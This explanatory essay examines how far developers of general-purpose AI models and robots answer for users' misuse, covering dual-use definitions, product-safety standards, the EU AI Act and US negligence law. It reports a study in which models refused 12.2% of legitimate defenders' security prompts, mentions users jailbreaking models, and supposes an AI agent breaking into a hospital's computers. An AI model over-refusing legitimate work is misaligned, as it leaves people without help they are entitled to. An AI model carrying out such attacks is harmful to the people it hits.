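# Developer responsibility for the misuse of general-purpose AI and robot platforms

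## What dual use means when a product has no fixed purpose

A general-purpose platform is an AI model or robot that its developer sells without a fixed task, for buyers to adapt to their own uses. Examples include a language model that answers questions and writes computer code, and a walking robot to which the customer adds a camera or an arm. Most buyers do ordinary things with such products, but a few set out to hurt someone. Developer responsibility for misuse concerns how far the organisation that builds the platform, and controls its design, release and updates, must answer for the harm those few do, and what it can do beforehand to prevent it. Engineers and arms-control officials discussed this problem under the name "dual use" long before modern AI.

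### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

In export control, dual use means civilian and military use. The US Export Administration Regulations, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) quote in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, use the term only for items that have both civil applications and applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief on AI and export rules, takes much the same definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement, recognised by 42 countries, on dual-use technologies.

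The term "dual use" dates from 1982 or earlier. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, mentions a list of "dual-use items" maintained by COCOM, the committee through which most NATO countries and Japan coordinated their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc and China. That history is an appendix to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which made dual use one of its tests for restricting university research. Writers on the subject tend to date the term to the 1990s. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found nothing earlier than 1993.

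The older date matters a little because the term was then used for goods that worried officials and that they could list, such as computer hardware and machines for grinding ball bearings. CFG points out that dual-use controls still depend on identifying specific uses of a technology, which is hard for an AI model when even its testers struggle to establish everything it can do.

Outside export control, the term is usually broader and covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses. Righetti and Boulanin adopt this sense for robotics, and their examples show why the distinction between civilian and military use is the wrong one for a product on public sale. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program, to build kamikaze drones, and the Islamic State has used commercial drones in attacks. Both are military uses of civilian technology, yet few people would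 judge them alike, and Righetti and Boulanin decline to equate military use with misuse. Many harmful uses are also not military, such as stalking someone with a camera strapped to a robot.

The broad sense is also flawed, because it covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which people need every day but which also accounts for at least half of knife crimes. If a possible bad use were enough, the knife would be dual use, along with the hammer and the car, and the label would not help a manufacturer decide what to do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think it would be "very strange" to hold the knife-maker responsible for a stabbing. They suggest narrowing the category by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

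The philosopher of science John Forge narrows the category differently in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009). He argues that a category based on mere possibility would be "unmanageably large", and offers a provisional definition. An item, whether knowledge, technology or artefact, is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use it in an improvised weapon. Weapons development must not be the item's intended or primary purpose. Forge counts something as a threat only if some group actually intends the bad use, so the classification can change with time and place. Scissors, for example, are dual use only between the airport security screen and the baggage claim. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply because people have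 made bombs from it.

Neither test fits AI models and robots very well. Forge's test is about weapons, so it covers a robot with a gun bolted to its back but not fraud or stalking, and it leaves others to define "sufficiently". The large-scale test covers a model that can write a million fraudulent letters but not a robot that injures one person. It is still useful to consider, as both tests do, how likely a harmful use is and how bad it would be. But as Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue, "dual use" describes what a technology can do and cannot serve as a moral judgment of it. The term also doesn't settle whether having many uses excuses the maker.

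### Product safety starts from a stated use

Makers of ordinary machines follow an established routine for assessing harm. The international reference is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100. A revision was still in draft in 2026, with DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) open to public comment until 14 September. The designer first determines the machine's limits, which include its purpose, the space it needs, and how long it should last. The designer then lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and estimates the risk of each by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. If the designer judges a risk too high, they change the design, add guards, or warn the user.

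This routine depends on two definitions. Intended use is use "in accordance with the information for use provided in the instructions". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use "in a way not intended by the designer" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The maker of a hedge trimmer, for example, intends an adult to hold it in both hands and cut hedges. People on ladders will predictably reach out with one hand, so a careful maker fits a control that stops the blade unless both hands are on it. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short note from a German standards commission, describes the same order of work under European machinery law, where the analysis begins with the intended use and then covers faults and predictable misuse.

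The first step fails for a general-purpose platform, because a developer that has stated no use has set no limits and has no list of tasks to check for hazards. Foreseeable misuse is also undefined, because the term means a departure from an intended use. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), guidance from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, provides a fallback for products that come without this information, defining their intended use as whatever people can generally expect of them. This works for an unlabelled hammer, but people can generally expect a language model to attempt nearly anything they type, so the fallback sets few limits.

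The same difficulty arises in European AI law. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in accordance with a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It ties the intended purpose to the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, goes slightly too far when it complains that the definition leaves open whose intention counts. But the Act attaches an intended purpose to an AI *system*, and it defines a general-purpose AI *model* by the wide range of distinct tasks it can perform. The first to write down a purpose may therefore be a company that built its product on the model and has never dealt with the model's developer.

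The CEN and CENELEC guidance limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to lawful behaviour in good faith, such as the one-handed gardener's. It classes deliberate unlawful use as "abuse", which manufacturers and standards writers need not consider except in some areas, such as security. The usual method therefore also mostly leaves out the misuse that matters for developer responsibility, which is deliberate use of a platform to cause harm. A robot maker could follow the method faithfully without considering how a criminal might use the robot, and a better instruction manual would not close that gap.

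Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron because such a system has no fixed purpose. Dobbe works in system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. On that view, nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone. This premise seems right, but a developer can still usefully rule out particular harms without being able to certify every use.

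### A robot and a question

The first of two examples is a four-legged robot, about the size of a large dog, that anyone can buy. It has a payload mount on its back, a set of rails and sockets that supply power and data to whatever the owner attaches. Owners fit cameras to inspect factories or gas sensors to check for leaks, but the same mount can also hold a weapon. The mount is commercially useful because the robot can carry payloads the developer knows nothing about.

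The second is a security question put to an AI model: "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism keeps malicious software on a computer after a restart. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Defensive Refusal Bias* and observe that a defender trying to remove the software and an attacker hoping to copy it would ask in the same words. They studied 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Although every prompt came from a defender, three AI models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them.

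Developers can ask users why they want help, but attackers can lie, so *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) treats stated purpose as unreliable. The difficulty isn't limited to specialists. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, notes that one person may want a phishing email polished while another wants help stringing a scammer along.

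An injury involving one of these products counts as misuse when the owner or customer means to do the harm and the product works as designed. Suppose the robot hurts a passer-by. If it slipped on wet steps during a routine inspection, that was an accident. If a faulty sensor sent it into a crowd, it malfunctioned. If a stranger broke into its software over the network and drove it at someone, that was hacking, and the owner is among the victims. Righetti and Boulanin separate hacking from dual use on similar grounds, tracing it to inadequate software security. A customer who uses prompts to get around an AI model's restrictions is still misusing it, because they had legitimate access all along.

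The distinction between accidents and misuse matters because they need different remedies. Better sensors and steadier legs prevent accidents and malfunctions, but they also make the robot more useful to someone who wants to hurt people with it. Making a robot more reliable can therefore make it less safe when someone misuses it. Dobbe objects that much work on AI safety confuses safety with reliability.

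### Who knows the use, and who can stop it

Other companies often come between the developer and the person who does the harm. An integrator builds a product or service on someone else's platform. For example, a security firm may sell a robot with its own patrol software, or a software company may put a chat window on top of a model. A seller passes the goods on. The EU AI Act has its own names for these roles for AI, and one company may fill several of them.

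| Role | Name in the EU AI Act | What it can know | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | What the platform is able to do; for a hosted model, also what people ask of it | Design, release, updates, terms of sale |
| Integrator | Downstream provider | The particular application and the customers it serves | Added hardware, software and filters; its own customers' access |
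| Seller | Importer or distributor | Who is buying and where the goods are going | Whether the sale goes ahead |
| User | Deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional | The real purpose | What the platform does on the day |

Those lower in the table know more about the product's purpose, while those higher up have more power over its design. The developer of the robot could remove the payload mount but doesn't know which buyer is dangerous. The shop that meets the buyer can refuse to sell to that person but can't change the machine. The Act's term for the user, "deployer", excludes private individuals acting for personal reasons, and many people who misuse a robot or a chatbot will fall into that group. Separate rules determine when a developer is liable for what such a user does.

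The developer's position also depends on where the product is after the sale, which differs between the two examples. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and every request goes through them. The developer can keep records, make the model decline requests, close an account, or replace the model for every customer overnight. It still cannot be sure what a user intends, but it may see the persistence question alongside many others that make the purpose clearer.

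Once a robot is sold, its developer may keep some control through software updates or an online account, but the owner can disconnect it and attach whatever fits the mount. The developer has even less control over a model with open weights, meaning that its parameters have been published for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw the copies. According to Forge, a failure to control the supply of an artefact on one occasion is not permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known. A robot maker that has sold to the wrong person can refuse the next order and redesign the next version, and the harm already possible is limited to the machines already sold. Published weights are more like the knowledge, because each copy can be used to make more copies without the developer's help.

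## Whether having many uses excuses the maker

A developer may admit that some people misuse its platform but deny liability for the harm because the platform has many other uses. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made this case in a statement that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Howard argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. If creators were liable, he expected only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" to make such tools. He wanted governments to regulate risky applications, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, instead of model development.

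### The excuse at its strongest

Howard's point about control is an old one in computing. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a paper on removing information from AI models, recalls computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the hope of building a machine that will run every program except the bad ones. A PC is useful because its owner can adapt it to almost any task, but the same flexibility lets the owner infringe copyright or design a dangerous molecule. A toaster is too limited to be misused in these ways, but that also makes it much less useful.

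The excuse also appeals to the user's free choice. *Meaningful human control* (2021) gives the example of a hammer. If the head flies off and injures someone, the manufacturer is responsible, but if the owner uses the hammer as a weapon, the owner is. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* quotes a commenter who says much the same of cars, ladders, knives and printing presses, and who calls liability for their misuse "an absurd overreach which ignores people's agency". Customers also have an interest in limiting the maker's liability. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a "Reverse Spider-Man Principle", that with great responsibility comes great power. A company that must answer for what its customers do has good reason to watch them and to turn away anyone it distrusts.

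Holding developers liable for misuse could also stop some tools from being built. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a platform technology on which practically all social, economic and scientific activity will come to depend. It argues that providers of such technologies in the United States have long had strong protection against lawsuits over what users do with them, and predicts that any liability regime for the most advanced AI would in practice make developers pay no matter how careful they had been. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that, from the printing press to deepfakes, alarm at new technology has repeatedly led to laws that protect established firms and discourage experiment.

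Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that no US law protects software in general from liability. In one of its examples, Snap faced claims after some terrible car crashes over a "speed filter" that displayed how fast the user was travelling. Although the drivers chose to speed, the filter gave them a reason to do so.

One version of the argument is about how to regulate AI and makes no claim about blame. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that the same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, and that each use carries its own risks. A rule for the model as a whole has to ignore those differences, so regulators must rely on what they can measure, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are poor guides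 to most harms. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rules for particular uses and their effects.

### Why other uses do not settle the matter

In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the excuse that a technology has many uses intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it isn't obvious why its other uses should override the harmful ones. They presented the paper as a poster at the *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw ’24)* in July 2024.

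The good that a platform does can justify selling it without justifying every decision about how to design it or whom to supply. Similarly, if a factory makes a valuable medicine but pollutes a river, the medicine is a good reason to keep the factory open, but it doesn't excuse leaving a cheap filter off the waste pipe.

Grimmelmann and Widder don't always reject the appeal to generality. They identify six factors that explain when it is persuasive, and apply them to generative AI. A company therefore can't excuse itself just by calling its product general-purpose, but must also show how that generality relates to the harm in question.

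Howard is right that no developer can ensure that nobody misuses a model, but a critic doesn't need to demand that. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* itself claims only that no single method will block harmful uses in every context, and it allows that developers can constrain different parts of a system in different ways. A developer that can't stop every misuse may still be able to stop some with little effort. It has to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the legitimate use it blocks, which is called the misuse-use tradeoff, and the balance can differ from one function of a product to the next.

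When a user asks an AI model how a persistence mechanism works, the legitimate uses of the answer excuse the developer for letting the model give it. Refusing would block a good deal of honest work by defenders and barely slow an attacker who can read about the subject elsewhere. If the same user then asks the model to install the mechanism on a hospital's computers without the staff noticing, the legitimate uses excuse the developer much less. A security tester might want that with the hospital's permission, but such users are much rarer and the possible harm is much greater.

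The developer also has a good excuse for putting a payload mount on the robot, since nobody could fit a gas sensor without it. But that doesn't excuse everything the developer does with the robot. If a customer posts a video of the robot carrying a loaded rifle and then orders ten more robots, the fact that factory inspectors use the same mount doesn't justify filling the order.

Marc Raibert, founder of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has said he doesn't think "the robots by themselves are scary". Ware, in *A Tech Blame Game*, takes this to mean that technology is morally neutral and only its applications are good or bad. Ware calls this position naive or wilfully ignorant when dangerous applications are easy to foresee. Ware would also consider how much power and knowledge each person had, and whether anyone tried to stop the harm, when judging responsibility.

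The advice to regulate uses doesn't excuse the developer either. A legislature may sensibly regulate hiring software rather than models, but a developer may still have sold its model carelessly. Wang and colleagues themselves want regulation to cover the whole "risk chain" behind a harmful use, a chain that usually includes the developer.

### What a developer can foresee

Trusilo and Danks (2024) reject the comparison with the hammer-maker in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*. The paper covers developers whose civilian AI is used in conflict, not companies that set out to make weapons or security products. They hold that those who build, sell and deploy AI are morally responsible for its reasonably foreseeable uses, even those they didn't intend.

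They explain the principle with a machine that kills a random person whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who breathes at that rate without ever having heard of the machine causes a death but isn't to blame for it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame because they could have foreseen the harm, even if they refused to think about where the rock would land.

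Trusilo and Danks think developers of civilian AI can reasonably foresee four outcomes:

- **Active conflict.** Image-recognition software on an unarmed commercial drone can find a target, and a person can then send a cheap armed drone to hit it.
- **Support for conflict.** Armed groups and states can use civilian AI for logistics, for propaganda, or for sifting data from phones and videos. US Special Operations Command has for years used off-the-shelf AI against groups such as the Islamic State and al-Qaeda.
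- **Strain on the law of armed conflict.** That law depends on telling military targets from civilian ones. If soldiers rely on a civilian AI system, the system may become a lawful target, and its developer's staff may be in danger.
- **"Gray zone" conflict, meaning hostile acts short of war.** A state might use a model from a second country to spread disinformation during a third country's election.

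Trusilo and Danks also argue that AI differs from earlier civilian technologies that were adapted for war. Flight technology can make a missile fly, but unlike AI, it can't help design the next missile or combine data from many sensors to choose a target. Palantir, a company with many military clients, has demonstrated a battlefield assistant that runs on a modified open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks know of no evidence that EleutherAI designed the original model for use in conflict.

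Foreseeability alone seems too broad a test of responsibility, because the maker of kitchen knives can also foresee that someone will use one to stab a person. A maker can easily predict that some customers will do harm, but before it can change anything it needs to know which ones and how, which is much harder to predict. Trusilo and Danks say they need no precise line, since the use of civilian AI in conflict is plainly foreseeable. That is true of conflict in general, but knowing that someone will use a product in a war gives an engineer little guidance on what to change. The prediction also covers uses that few people would condemn, such as Ukraine's use of commercial facial recognition to identify dead soldiers.

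The principle is more plausible because the responsibility is only *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless something defeats it. Trusilo and Danks argue that developers can reduce or even remove it by taking steps to make the foreseeable harm less likely. They propose three linked actions.

The first action is "multi-perspective capability testing." Before release, the developer would have panels of non-experts, such as college students, use the system, and would compare their performance with that of experts, such as experienced military commanders. The test is meant to show how much the system improves an untrained person's ability to plan an attack. To isolate that effect, the developer would also need to test students working without the system. The second action is watermarking, with one hidden mark in the model's weights and another in its outputs. Developers would check suspicious material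 for their own marks through a clearinghouse with restricted access. Finally, developers would monitor their systems for conflict-related use and report it through a government-run system.

Trusilo and Danks use an invented case to show how the actions work together. Activists notice a disinformation campaign against an election and report it to the clearinghouse. A company finds its watermark in the material and learns that the source is a version of its model that somebody has fine-tuned, or adapted with further training. It then changes the model or restricts access to it, adds the case to its tests, and tells other developers.

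By Trusilo and Danks's own standard, an action reduces a developer's responsibility if it makes the harm less likely. The three actions meet this standard to different degrees. Testing makes harm less likely only if the developer acts on the results. If a developer finds that its model lets students plan an attack as competently as officers do, and releases the model unchanged, the developer is more to blame than it was before the test. Watermarks, like a robot's serial number, mostly help investigators after someone has been hurt. Trusilo and Danks knew of no existing watermarks in model weights when they wrote. They concede that an investigator would need access to the model involved to find one, and that people can remove watermarks from outputs fairly easily.

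Monitoring prevents the most harm, but only while the developer can see and control the system. If the campaigners in the invented case run downloaded weights on their own machines, the company can recognise its mark and improve its next model, but it can't stop the campaign. Trusilo and Danks also dismiss privacy objections too quickly. They argue that companies already commercialise user data almost everywhere, so a developer that cites privacy is trying to avoid responsibility. But companies' trade in people's data doesn't show that people have accepted surveillance, and some developers keep few records for good reasons.

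The three actions can therefore reduce a developer's responsibility, most clearly when the developer hosts the model and acts on what it learns. They seem less likely to eliminate that responsibility when the developer has published the weights.

### Dividing responsibility along the chain

Trusilo and Danks concentrate on what the developer must do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis ask how to divide responsibility for a particular harmful outcome. They want to shift the "burden of duality" from the manufacturer alone to all the people who contributed to the damaging part of that outcome. For a language model, they list the programmers who design the base model, those who design its controls, the people who choose the training data, the makers of any plugins, the company that builds on the model, and the final user.

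Their reason is that researchers should not be liable for everything a system might one day do. They argue that unlimited responsibility treats a technology as part of its creator's body and leads to the "infantilization of technology". They prefer a limited responsibility, like that of parents for their children. They also warn that developers who try to rule out every bad output will leave models permanently limited to childspeak.

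Experience in biology partly supports them. After alarming research on influenza viruses, US guidelines asked scientists to consider misuse scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that such language was nearly impossible to apply in the laboratory, and that the guidelines had little lasting effect on science. A conscientious researcher who had to foresee every misuse would not know when to stop looking.

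The comparison with parents fails in an important respect, though. A parent's responsibility shrinks because the child grows up and becomes responsible instead, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis insist that a chatbot is not a moral agent and can never take on responsibility. Any responsibility the developer gives up must therefore pass to other people, and somebody has to show that those people can bear it.

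*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that companies that modify a model may foresee the risks of their changes more readily than its original developer could. For example, a security firm that adds patrol software to a four-legged robot knows that the robot will confront strangers at night, which the robot's developer may not know. But the firm relies on the developer to tell it how the robot behaves when someone blocks its path, and the same paper suggests that official guidance could help downstream companies press for such information. The developer remains responsible for what it alone knows and for passing that information on.

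Sharing responsibility can also dilute it. If six parties each assume that the other five are taking care, the user may encounter no safeguards. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see a need for criteria for dividing responsibility and call on others to draw them up.

### The user's free act, and the difference between enabling and doing

In law, a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act) is an independent act that breaks the causal chain between one person's conduct and a later injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will use this as a defence when a user jailbreaks a model (gets round its restrictions with clever prompts). The paper would allow the defence only where the jailbreak was sophisticated, and calls it unconscionable for a developer to keep weak safeguards and then blame the user for defeating them.

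Negligence law governs how courts apply this idea, but the moral reasoning doesn't depend on the courts. A safeguard exists to stop people who freely choose to do harm, so a locksmith whose lock opens with any key can't blame a burglary entirely on the burglar. A developer has a much stronger case for blaming the attacker if getting past the safeguards took rare skill and weeks of work.

Blaming the user doesn't clear the developer of responsibility. *Let's Play the Blame Game, for Sure* uses drunk driving as an example. Society condemns drunk drivers and campaigns against drunk driving. Carmakers also fit airbags and crumple zones because some people will drive drunk anyway, and this doesn't excuse the driver.

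Still, it matters how much of the harmful work the user does. Most people think doing harm is worse than enabling someone else to do it. When an owner bolts a rifle to a robot, the owner supplies, mounts and aims the weapon. The developer has supplied a walking platform with a power socket, which enables the harm only fairly remotely. An explanation of a persistence mechanism is also remote from any attack, because the user still has to write the malicious software and get it onto somebody's computer.

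A model that writes a fraudulent letter is closer to the harm, since the letter itself deceives the victim. The developer's choices also affect how well the model does such work. Grimmelmann makes a similar point about copyright in a blog summary of an essay he wrote with A. Feder Cooper. They argue that a model is unlike a video recorder or other general-purpose copying device because it is better at producing some outputs than others, and decisions in training and system design influence which ones. The argument concerns copied text, but it also applies to misuse wherever training has made a model good at a harmful task.

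The distinction becomes harder to apply when an AI system acts over many steps. Just Security observes that criminal law has traditionally focused on the operator of a technology, and that systems which plan and carry out tasks themselves make it harder to tell a tool from an actor. The developer of a system used for fraud is not the fraudster, since it never intended the fraud. But "we only supplied a tool" describes such a system less accurately than it describes a hammer, because the system picks the victims, writes to them and answers their replies.

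### Chosen ignorance and replaceable makers

A developer that didn't know about a misuse has a good excuse only if it could not reasonably have found out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that developers claim to predict the benefits of AI while their lawyers argue that nobody could have predicted the harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has admitted building a business around a powerful technology without first asking what problem it solved. A developer in that position can't easily plead that it had already judged that the benefits outweighed the harms.

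Some developers give up control over how their work is used, then cite that lack of control as an excuse. *That's important, but* (2023) describes an interview study of contributors to open-source deepfake software, which people use to make convincing fake videos. The contributors felt unable to control how others used their work, given the core principle of open source. They were right, but they had given up that control by choosing to publish. Publishing can be the right choice, because outsiders can study and improve what they can download. But the developer has to weigh the loss of control before publishing, and can't treat it as bad luck afterwards.

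Written prohibitions can be another way for a developer to avoid looking for misuse. A developer that forbids fraud in its terms of use shows that it foresaw fraud. Yet *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported that no model creator was known to have gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even when there was clear evidence of misuse. A developer can enforce its terms in other ways, such as closing accounts, but a ban that it never enforces is poor evidence that it tried to prevent misuse.

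Developers also argue that if they hadn't built a capability, someone else would have. This argument has some factual basis. Trusilo and Danks observed that almost anyone with an internet connection could get open models as capable as the best models of a year earlier. Grinbaum and Adomaitis contrast models like Stanford's Alpaca, a language model that others could reproduce cheaply, with nuclear weapons, which need rare and closely guarded materials. Where equivalent tools are already available, a platform's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do, may be small.

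The argument that someone else would have built the technology anyway fails as a general excuse. Every developer in a race can make it, which would leave none of them responsible for a harm they produced together. It also undercuts any appeal to the technology's benefits, since someone else would have supplied those too. And even a delay has value, because it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have the tool.

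A careful developer can argue that by staying in the market it keeps customers away from a careless rival. This argument may justify building the platform, but only with the safeguards that make it better than the rival's. An engineer deciding whether to quit faces a related question, but the facts differ because the employer can usually hire a replacement.

### Where the two sides agree and where they part

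Few people on either side doubt that users are answerable for harm they set out to do, or that makers are answerable for products that break. Trusilo and Danks, who ask a good deal of developers, excuse them for what they could not have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would excuse them when a sophisticated attacker defeats a serious safeguard. On the other side, *Law Proofing the Future* opposes special laws for new technologies but regards the ordinary common law as a powerful way to govern them. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, the use of negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care) as the main legal rule for developing and releasing AI models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would not go even that far, but many defenders of general-purpose tools could accept that a developer should take reasonable care against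 misuse it can foresee.

Howard and his critics disagree about whether care to prevent misuse should begin with the model or only with its application. Howard would regulate the application, which works well for a hospital or a court because each has managers whom a regulator can inspect and fine. But this works badly when someone uses a chatbot at home to commit fraud. That person belongs to no regulated sector and gets the chatbot directly from its developer, who may be the only party besides the police able to prevent the harm. Howard's critics therefore have the better argument, at least for functions that a developer can restrict without hindering much legitimate use.

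The other disagreement is about who pays when the developer took reasonable care but somebody was still hurt. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities where people are legally required to pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Howard would reply that only large companies could afford to develop AI on those terms. The tiger is an imperfect comparison for misuse, because it can hurt someone without anyone misusing it. But the victim of a misused robot never agreed to bear the risk, and the person who misused it may have no money or may never be found. Someone can think the developer blameless in such a case and still think it should pay.

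## When the law holds a developer liable for what a user does

Suppose a criminal gets an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury. The police never find the criminal, so the patient sues the model's developer. In the United States, the patient would probably sue for negligence, alleging that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

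To succeed, the patient must prove all five elements listed in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), each to a likelihood of more than 50%. The developer must have owed a duty of care and breached it. The breach must in fact have caused the injury, and the connection must be close enough for the law to count, which lawyers call proximate cause. The injury must also be of a kind that the law compensates. The details vary between states.

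### Duty and injury

Judges decide whether a duty exists. Usually nobody disputes it, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Crime by someone else is an important exception. Choi notes that a person generally has no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless, for example, they have custody of the third party or actively made the danger worse. The patient would argue that the developer made the danger worse by giving a criminal skills he lacked. The developer would answer that it sold a general-purpose product in the ordinary way.

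Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold driving licences. Courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable when a thief takes something very dangerous from it and the resulting harm is severe and highly foreseeable. A developer that poorly secures the weights of a dangerous model may therefore owe a duty to the thief's victims, even in a state that would shield it from liability for ordinary sales.

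The patient's injury is bodily, so that element is easily met. Someone who loses only money to an AI-written fraud has a much weaker claim, since courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss. There are exceptions, including some data breaches, but the rule prevents many fraud victims from recovering their losses, even though language models make fraud easier. Ramakrishnan would close part of this gap by having courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

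### Breach and the Hand formula

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. Judge Learned Hand put this idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Lawyers and economists now usually apply his formula at the margin, to one further precaution at a time. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

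B < ΔP × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, ΔP is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm.

In a hypothetical case, a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $500 million harm from 3% to 2%. The safeguard saves an expected 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, so leaving it out is negligent. If a second safeguard also cost $2 million but lowered the chance by only another 0.2 percentage points, it would save an expected $1 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

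In a misuse case, the two sides would argue mostly about what these numbers should include. Suppose the first safeguard also blocks legitimate work worth $4 million, an example of the misuse-use tradeoff. If the court counts that loss as part of the burden, the burden rises to $6 million and the developer was right to leave the safeguard out. Marginal risk affects the other side of the formula. If three-quarters of the criminals whom the safeguard stops would do the same harm with another tool, the safeguard lowers the chance of harm by only a quarter of a percentage point. It then saves $1.25 million, which is less than its $2 million cost.

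Juries rarely do this calculation. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a given model is to be used in an attack on a hospital, and judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Both sides would therefore point to what other developers do. In Choi's account, a developer couldn't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, or defend itself by citing industry standards if the whole industry was careless, but it wouldn't have to adopt cutting-edge research.

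Choi also suggests that a more lenient test, borrowed from medicine, may suit AI better for now. A developer would pass it by following an established practice in its field, even if other experts disagreed with that practice. The test seems too lenient for misuse, because the companies that set the practice would not suffer the harm.

The patient may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer negligence from a model's clearly flawed behaviour, without expert evidence. The doctrine fits a chatbot that encourages suicide better than a model that obeys a criminal, which hasn't obviously malfunctioned. But one proposed definition of malfunction covers a model that acts much as a human agent would and does something that would be a serious crime for a human. That would include a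 model that carries out the hospital break-in itself, but not one that only explained how a persistence mechanism works.

### Causation and the criminal's own act

The patient must next show that the injury would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. Showing that the criminal used the model isn't enough. If the developer skipped a safety test, the patient must show that the test would have led it to withhold the model or add a safeguard, and that doing so would have prevented the attack. The developer will reply that the criminal would have got round the safeguard or used a rival's model.

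Courts can relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

This helps less when nobody can tell which model the criminal used, which is more likely with downloaded weights than with a hosted model whose use is logged. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release downloadable weights, the riskier option. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, because a developer who chooses the riskier option without a good reason is more likely to be found careless.

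The developer's last argument is that the criminal's free choice broke the causal chain. This can succeed when the crime was unforeseeable, but it is much weaker when the developer's conduct was careless because of the risk of crime. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, but thinks the developer has a better defence when a third party has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. A developer is less likely to succeed by blaming the AI system itself. In California, a 2025 statute, AB 316, forbids defendants to use an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

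Claims against a developer over a user's crime are most likely to fail on duty, which a judge can decide before trial, or on factual cause, where the victim has to prove what a determined criminal would have done if the developer had acted differently.

### Foreseeability when an agent acts alone

Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, and it becomes harder to judge when an AI agent carries out many steps without supervision. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) finds that plaintiffs injured by such agents face their worst obstacle at the duty stage. Courts in some states, such as New York, examine the particular facts before recognising a duty. A developer there can argue at the outset that nobody could have predicted such an unusual chain of events, and the case may end before a jury hears it.

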